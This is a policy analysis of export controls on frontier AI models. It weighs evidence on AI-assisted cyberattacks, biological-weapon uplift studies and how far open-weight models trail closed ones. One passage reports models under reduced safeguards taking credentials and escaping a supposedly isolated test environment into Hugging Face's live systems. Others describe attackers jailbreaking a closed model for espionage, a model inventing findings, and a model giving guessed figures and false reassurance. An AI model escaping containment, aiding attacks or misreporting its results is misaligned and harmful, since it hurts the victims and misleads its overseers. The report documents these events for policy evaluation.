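Tests on real software show a similar jump. Irregular, a security company that evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, tests models on 226 difficult challenges based on real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, or 38 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 percent.

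The Hugging Face breach in July is the clearest case of closed models breaking into another company's live systems without an attacker directing them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably blame the weak containment and the decision to reduce the safeguards, but the breach also required models capable of carrying it out.

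The models' improvement is more certain than its pace. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or almost tripled in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months in February, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But AISI has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more. It also limits how much text a model may process per task, because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a figure.

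### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker needs a weakness in the target's software and a working way to take advantage of it, called an exploit. Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview was a leap forward both in finding weaknesses and in developing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds good support for the claim about exploits but not for the one about finding weaknesses.

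Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't show how far apart the two models are, though Epoch considers Mythos much better at developing exploits. Epoch also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview often achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while earlier models rarely did.

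Some skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that OpenAI released it without a catastrophe. Epoch attributes part of this dispute to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing partners received a stronger version in April. That version finished AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, where every other model had failed, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no earlier model had completed all of AISI's simulations. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence because OpenAI released it with safeguards and a serious intrusion can go unnoticed for months.

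The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded, and the total rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase may not be due to Mythos alone, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so organizations were spending far more on looking for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos.

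This distinction matters to the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak. If the jailbreak only helped users find flaws, as Anthropic's tests suggested, Epoch's review implies that attackers gained little from it. If it gave them working exploits, as David Sacks's account implies, they gained something that was scarce at the time. Attackers can also use flaws that software companies have already announced and patched, since anyone who hasn't installed the patch is still exposed. A model that quickly turns announcements into exploits leaves those users less time to install it. Epoch expects that wide access to Mythos-level ability would force organizations to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

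### Getting a closed model to help

A laboratory score with the safeguards off shows what an attacker could do with stolen weights or a perfect jailbreak, not what an ordinary subscriber can do. Mathur reports that AISI notes real attackers have to get around safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the network, and evade the defenders or act faster than they do.

The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented case of attackers using a closed model. The hackers targeted roughly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, but broke into only a few. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The model also overstated some findings and invented others, so the hackers had to check its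 work.

That 80 to 90 percent is the model's share of the labor, which is different from uplift, the improvement over what the same people could do without the model. A state-sponsored group presumably had staff who could have done the work themselves. If it delegated that much, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations, though time spent checking invented results would reduce that number. The group might therefore have attacked more organizations than it otherwise would have, without breaking into any that it couldn't have reached before. Independent analysts came to a similar view, finding that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the operation was new in its coordination and volume.

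Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It could see the group's requests, which outsiders could not, but it also sells security products and benefits from looking vigilant. The case shows that determined attackers could deceive a leading closed model in 2025, and that monitoring could find them afterward. Developers can report only the campaigns they catch, so we don't know how many others went undetected. We also don't know how well the same deception would work on the safeguards of late 2026.

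### The attacks of fall 2026

On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Security testers originally designed these frameworks for authorized work. The one receiving the most attention is ARTEX, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers reportedly used it to break into European Commission systems in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups have it.

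On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the tools automate every step from scanning a target to stealing data, and that the campaigns have targeted governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The FBI named no victims or attackers. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

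The press has reported some of the targets. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recent attacks reached an unclassified CIA system, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China carried them out using ARTEX, but the agencies have not confirmed this. The Jakarta Post also lists AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and a British department.

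The most useful fact for export controls would be which models the attackers used. A framework such as ARTEX is only the software around a model, so knowing that somebody used ARTEX doesn't tell us whether the model was Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The NCSC names two sources of models, "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell customers access through accounts the resellers control, presumably often to closed models whose developers would have refused those customers. The NCSC doesn't estimate how much of the activity comes from each source.

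The security company CrowdStrike points more firmly to open models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its analyst Eric Loui, who is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said that older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, worked well enough for many of these groups. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

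| Case | Model the attackers used |
|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Closed, Anthropic's own service |
| Rise reported by the NCSC | Open models or resold access, shares unknown |
| Groups tracked by CrowdStrike | Older open models for many, others not stated |
| Campaigns in the FBI's December warning | Not stated |
| Attacks on US federal systems | Not stated, ARTEX suspected |

Only the campaign in the first row has been tied to a closed model that the attackers accessed through its developer. More such cases may exist among the unknowns, because attackers have good reason to conceal which model they use, and victims' logs record the incoming traffic but not the model that produced it. However, closed models may be overrepresented among the confirmed cases, because developers can see misuse on their own services, while nobody has a comparable view of open models running on private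 machines.

Incident counts don't show whether frontier models help attackers. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 31, 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The year ended just before the rise the agency describes, and the figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Reports could also increase because detection improved or victims became more willing to come forward. CISA's description, "numerous", doesn't give a number.

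### How much attackers gain

The NCSC says that the weaknesses attackers are exploiting are not new and that the tools offer no capability a typical attacker lacked. But it also says the tools provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Both statements can be true if the tools mainly increase the scale of attacks, so that an attacker who could already break into a badly maintained server can now try every such server in a country.

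AI agents can increase the number of victims even if they use old methods and succeed less often than human hackers, because they can attempt many more attacks. Suppose a criminal group could examine 100 organizations a month by hand and break into 2 percent of them. If an agent lets the group examine 5,000 a month and succeeds half as often, the number of victims rises from 2 to 50.

Attackers don't need the best model for a gain of this kind, which weakens the case for restricting it. If older versions of DeepSeek are good enough to find neglected servers, denying foreigners access to Fable 5 won't protect those servers. The case for restricting a frontier model is stronger for attacks on well-defended networks, but the evidence there comes mostly from simulations. Zero Energy suggests that the newest closed models have an advantage in such attacks, since an earlier OpenAI model failed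 in every attempt. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An experiment could measure this by giving skilled and unskilled people the same target, half of them with a frontier model and half with the best open model, and comparing how far they got.

The advantage may also be short-lived. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as expecting open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the frontier by four to six months. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July, however, found a clear gap between that open model and the best closed ones. A closed frontier model therefore probably gives attackers who go after hardened targets abilities they can't yet get from a model they can download, though perhaps for less than a year.

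### What defenders gain

Some of the strongest evidence for defensive gains comes from Project Glasswing. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare valued Mythos Preview's ability to show which minor bugs could combine into a serious attack, because its engineers then knew what to fix first. These are Epoch AI's summaries of reports by the project's partners, who received free credits and early access and so have some reason to report favorably.

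The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools they had used before. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws. It is also encouraging for defenders that Mythos found almost nothing left to attack in one of the most heavily audited programs in the world.

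The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested repair as well as discovery. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task, so automated repair was already cheap eight months before Mythos Preview. However, the organizers could check patches for the planted flaws more easily than companies usually can, because they knew the right answers.

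AISI got a similarly cheap result when it used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a cloud setup. One model found a serious weakness for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. An attacker would have needed to chain five steps to exploit the weakness, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI and the NCSC also see uses for such models in detecting threats, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

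But finding a flaw protects nobody until customers have installed a patch. Epoch's counts measure recorded flaws, so they don't show how many machines are safer. Installing patches in a hurry can also cause problems. Johnson reports that the recent US outages appear to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had identified. The NCSC now wants organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A large technology company might manage that, but a regional hospital probably can't.

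David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. That seems right, since attackers can tolerate far more mistakes. An attacker loses little if an agent fails nine times in ten, but a hospital can't accept an automated defender that shuts down the wrong system one time in ten. The FBI advises automating basic containment, such as isolating a machine or canceling stolen credentials, and having staff review it afterward, which accepts some of that risk for the sake of speed.

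Defenders have some lasting advantages, however. They can examine their own source code before releasing it, and one good patch protects every customer who installs it. The agents are also noisy, so an alert security team can usually detect them, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the agency has seen. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the brush. If he is right, attackers have the advantage while organizations fix old weaknesses, and delaying the spread of the most capable models has some value during that period.

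### Does this justify restricting foreigners?

Frontier models can now carry out attacks on weakly defended networks and, in simulation, on a hardened one. Attackers have misused a closed model at least once, and the trade in resold access suggests that others are doing so. Attackers have clearly gained speed and volume, but mostly from tools that US export licensing can't restrict. It is plausible that defenders will gain less than attackers over the next year or two. This evidence makes a reasonable case for delaying general release of the most capable models, keeping strong safeguards on them and giving defenders a head start.

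The case for restricting access by nationality is much weaker. The group behind the 2025 campaign was foreign, and officials suspect foreign hackers in the recent attacks on federal systems. But Anthropic's regional ban didn't keep the 2025 group out, and people who lie about their employer will also lie about their citizenship. A license requirement would stop them only if the developer can detect the lie or shuts off the model for everyone.

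Resold access makes this worse. The real shares are unknown, but suppose that of 100 foreign groups, 60 use open models, 30 buy access from resellers with accounts in American names, and 10 hold their own foreign accounts. An order that blocked only foreign persons, as Commerce wrote it in June, would stop the 10 but miss most of the 30 until the developer traced the resellers. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown would have stopped all 40 because it also cut off Americans. A developer that finds and closes the resellers' accounts could do nearly as well without cutting off legitimate customers abroad.

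A restriction on foreigners also applies to every law-abiding defender outside the United States. The European Commission, the Canadian government and a British department were among this fall's cyberattack targets, and all of them are foreign persons under US export law. RUSI, the British defense think tank, expects that in the short term many British organizations will have to rely on tools from frontier AI companies to find their own vulnerabilities.

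Cyber risk could still justify a short-term order against a named model if someone showed that a jailbreak gave ordinary users working exploits that no open model could produce. That evidence would support blocking everyone who could use the jailbreak, including Americans, until the developer fixed it. Restricting only foreigners would also require evidence that the danger came mainly from foreign accounts the developer could identify, and nothing public about the June jailbreak or the fall attacks shows that.

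## Do frontier models help make biological weapons?

In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. It cited the February 2024 annual threat assessment, in which the intelligence community said that AI could lower the barriers for non-experts. It also cited an April 2024 report in which the Department of Homeland Security raised the same concern about both states and non-state groups. For example, BIS said that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply step-by-step laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, so that people without training could produce a weapon at low cost.

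These were predictions about what models might do as they improved. The example also fitted the rule badly, because BIS had left out the October 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models, so the rule would mostly have covered large general-purpose ones. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether such general-purpose models give non-experts the help BIS described.

### Compared with what?

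An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with similar people who don't, and the result depends on what the second group is allowed to use. Suppose people with a model get 60 percent of a task right, people with internet search get 50 percent, and people with nothing get 10 percent. The model's uplift is 50 points compared with having nothing, but only 10 points compared with internet search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) therefore defines material uplift as the gain over other public research and tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums.

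Decisions about export licenses should arguably depend on how much more a closed model helps than the best open-weight model, because a foreigner who loses access to the closed model can still download the open one. The main studies use a less strict comparison, with the internet alone, so they measure what AI adds but not what a particular closed model adds.

### Written plans and virology questions

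The first controlled studies appeared in early 2024. At RAND, small teams playing attackers spent several weeks planning a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, on the stages of creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also describes the early controlled studies, now nearly three years old, as finding limited evidence of a gain over the internet.

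By 2025 models knew far more. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true one. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues, averaged about 22 percent. The best model of the time did better than 94 percent of them, even on questions from their own specialties, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

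The strict marking partly explains why the experts scored so low, since a virologist who misjudges one statement gets no credit for the others. The test also compares a model with an expert. It shows that expert troubleshooting advice is available for the price of a subscription, which is part of what BIS feared, but not whether a beginner can get that advice from a model and use it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had beginners draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which graders then scored. Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent and people with only the internet averaged 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues say this evidence contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. The 38-point difference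 is still large, but the test scored only written plans, which nobody tried to carry out.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of physical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They worked with a harmless stand-in. The organizers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

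Of these people, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

The AI group did better on some of the tasks. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

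The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only about 6 percent did. At that completion rate, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the study, and AI developers would presumably welcome a finding of little uplift. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, so a sponsor's preferences had little room to affect the result.

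### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains when they tested novices outside the laboratory. They gave 57 people questions and coding tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models of 2025. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and over 17 percent with the models, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds.

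On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts and 5 percent for novices without AI. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41 percent, experts 31 percent and novices with only the internet 10 percent. That test is more relevant to biological weapons because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential as weapons, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On molecular biology, experts scored 33 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent.

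AI did not improve scores on one problem set, a long virology design task. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper, and the internet group scored 58 percent, compared with 53 percent for the AI group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants got much of the help from the paper that they would otherwise have got from a model. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If they are right about the paper, much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right published science.

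They were most struck that 89.6 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure is a poor guide to today's products, because the models date from 2025 and there is little reason for a safeguard to block a test question that contains nothing explicitly hazardous. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, because ten people from non-scientific fields did all the written and multiple-choice work.

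### What the developers now conclude

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as past the lower threshold but not the higher. The company says nobody can be fully confident about whether a model has passed the lower threshold, and calls its classification conservative.

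Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the virology test, more than twice the expert average. Biology experts who planned catastrophic scenarios with it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. None rated it the equal of a world-leading specialist. It stated guessed figures as fact, made tenfold scaling errors, and reassured users about practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew the subject tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. That counts against the argument in the January 2025 rule, which concerns non-experts, because they are the least able to recognize bad advice.

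Planning scores keep rising. In Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, average scores ranged from 27 percent for the control group to 68 percent for the model working as an agent, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*. People assisted by the model still averaged 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The latest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November, and Anthropic again judged it below the higher threshold. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write a research plan. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's judgment but asks what score would have changed it, which is a fair question because the threshold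 has no numerical cutoff.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it also had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its "High" rating and the matching safeguards as a precaution. It gave GPT-5 the same rating. Companies assign these ratings when they are unwilling to rule out a risk, but people sometimes cite them as findings of uplift. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR want Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments, because the company currently both builds the model and decides whether it has crossed the risk threshold.

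### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Hands-on skill explains part of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory trial. A person can read how to avoid contaminating cells and still contaminate them. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

The models also frequently gave wrong advice, according to a review of the participants' conversations by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same kind of work, so a repeat of the trial today would probably find more uplift, though participants would still need practice.

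Using a model well is also a skill. Four in ten members of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and on many of the computer-based problem sets the models did better alone than when a novice used them. Participants also had only 156 hours in total and could not study at home, whereas an attacker might keep trying for years.

Other features made the trial easier than preparing a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, while an attacker would have to acquire both without attracting attention. Participants also worked on separate tasks and never had to complete a whole project.

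Some biosecurity researchers think the skill barrier is overstated. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But success in chemistry may not carry over to biology. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it made and used a nerve agent, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Still, five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the trial's core tasks, so the barrier doesn't stop everyone.

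### What a null result leaves open

The Active Site trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned ordinary beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on a few unusual people and on very small probabilities.

Suppose that over ten years 100 untrained people try to make a weapon that would kill a million, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding with the internet alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent, and the expected number of deaths is 10,000. If a model multiplies each person's chance by 1.42, the trial's central estimate, expected deaths rise by 4,200. They rise by about 16,000 at the top of the plausible range and fall by 2,600 at the bottom. The inputs are invented, but the trial's results are consistent with all three outcomes, and no affordable laboratory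 study would be large enough to distinguish between them.

Small gains could also multiply. If a model raised the chance of success 1.42-fold at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise nearly sixfold. The trial doesn't support this, since the pooled estimate for completing the three core tasks together was only 1.32. A single step that the model doesn't help with can also still stop an attacker.

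A null result is still evidence, and not every precaution is justified. Even a small probability that models help make biological weapons easily justifies a classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, though it inconveniences some legitimate researchers. A license requirement that cuts off every foreign user needs better evidence, including some reason to think it would stop the people who might build such weapons.

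### Non-experts and states

The biological argument applies most strongly to non-experts because they have the most to learn. A state weapons program already employs virologists, owns laboratories and can wait for results. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other governments mostly have to deter a state.

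States can still gain something. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) distinguished the danger of giving more people these abilities from the danger of making sophisticated actors more capable. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though the model fell short of the higher threshold. Experts are also better able than beginners to notice a model's mistakes, so they may get more out of an unreliable assistant.

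In September Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. Some requests about pathogens apparently came from foreign state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. This is a sign of state interest but doesn't prove a weapons program, since such laboratories also work on vaccines and public health. The same account quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who considers the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited and worries more about models trained directly on genetic data.

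Specialized biology models weaken the case for controlling general ones, at least where states are concerned. In August, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small model with good data can do this kind of work. A government with capable biologists could train or adapt one without using Claude or GPT.

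### Whom would a license stop?

| Would-be attacker | License for weights, as in January 2025 | License for all foreign access, as in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert who is a US citizen | No effect | No effect, unless the developer shuts the model off for everyone |
| Non-expert abroad | No effect, because a subscription is enough | Blocked, if the developer can identify foreign users |
| State program | Blocks a lawful copy but not a stolen one | Blocks accounts in its own name but not false ones |

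The first concern in the January 2025 rule was non-experts who need protocols and troubleshooting, but its license requirement would not have affected them. They would get that help by asking questions through an ordinary account, which the rule did not restrict.

Requiring a license for all foreign access comes closer. About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States, so a restriction on foreigners that worked perfectly would exclude most potential attackers, along with most of the world's doctors and vaccine researchers. But it would not cover Americans, who have easy access to laboratories and suppliers. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from an American scientist at an Army laboratory. A contagious disease released inside the United States would be as dangerous to the country as one brought in from abroad, so nationality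 is an even worse basis for screening users here than it is for cyberattacks.

Export law already covers the clearest cases without a new control on models, because BIS's 2009 advice applies to computing providers that knowingly assist work on biological weapons. But an attacker won't state that purpose, so the developer has to recognize a dangerous request itself. Once it can do that, it can refuse Americans and foreigners alike. Anthropic now puts biology safeguards on the general version of its model and lets biomedical organizations apply for the less restricted one (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

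Controls on materials also apply regardless of an attacker's nationality or which model the attacker used. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations. Models may learn to evade the screening of these orders. In Anthropic's September tests, though, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria of a screening-evasion test for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that the test is good evidence of whether the designs would work.

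Against state weapons programs, guarding the weights makes more sense than licensing access. A well-resourced program could run a copy of the model on its own machines with the safeguards removed, which is the situation Anthropic's June warning describes. But no developer was going to sell such a program a copy, so protection would have to come from preventing theft.

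## Can closed-model controls keep capability from rivals?

Even perfect security against theft would block only one of the ways around a control on closed models. A rival can also download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, train its own model on a closed model's answers (distillation), or use the closed model through a false or resold account. A thief gets everything the developer built and keeps it, while an account holder can use the full model, with its safeguards, until the developer closes the account. Distillation passes on part of the model's skill, and an open-weight model provides whatever capability another developer has achieved. The control's effect depends mostly on how soon the quickest of these routes gives a rival the ability that worries the government.

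### How far open models trail

In January 2025, as officials announced the first control on model weights, one told reporters that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China*. A week later, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Although DeepSeek had trained R1 under American chip controls, it claimed the model rivaled the leading proprietary systems at a fraction of the cost, as Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

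The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has since measured the lag with a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives many models the same tasks and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then looks for the earlier American model with the most similar ability. CAISI (2026) matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

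DeepSeek's own tests put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because the agency chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap while CAISI finds a widening one.

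British testers found a narrower gap when they looked only at cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found a shorter lag in cyber than overall for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June.

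| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

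These results are around the bottom of the official's range. They don't prove that the range was wrong in January 2025, since AISI's figures for that year overlap with it.

The difference in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. AISI previously estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled every eight months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. At AISI's newer estimate of 4.7 months, the same lead means tasks 2.8 times as long. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability grows.

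### Kimi K3 against the closed models

The joint British and American test of July 2026 covered Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Moonshot was already selling access to it as a service before the test and published the weights afterward under a custom license, TechInformed reports.

One part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can and is scored on the milestones it reaches. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent and GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

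The other part was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is the better comparison. Even so, an attacker who can keep retrying now has an open model that sometimes completes an attack on a weakly defended network.

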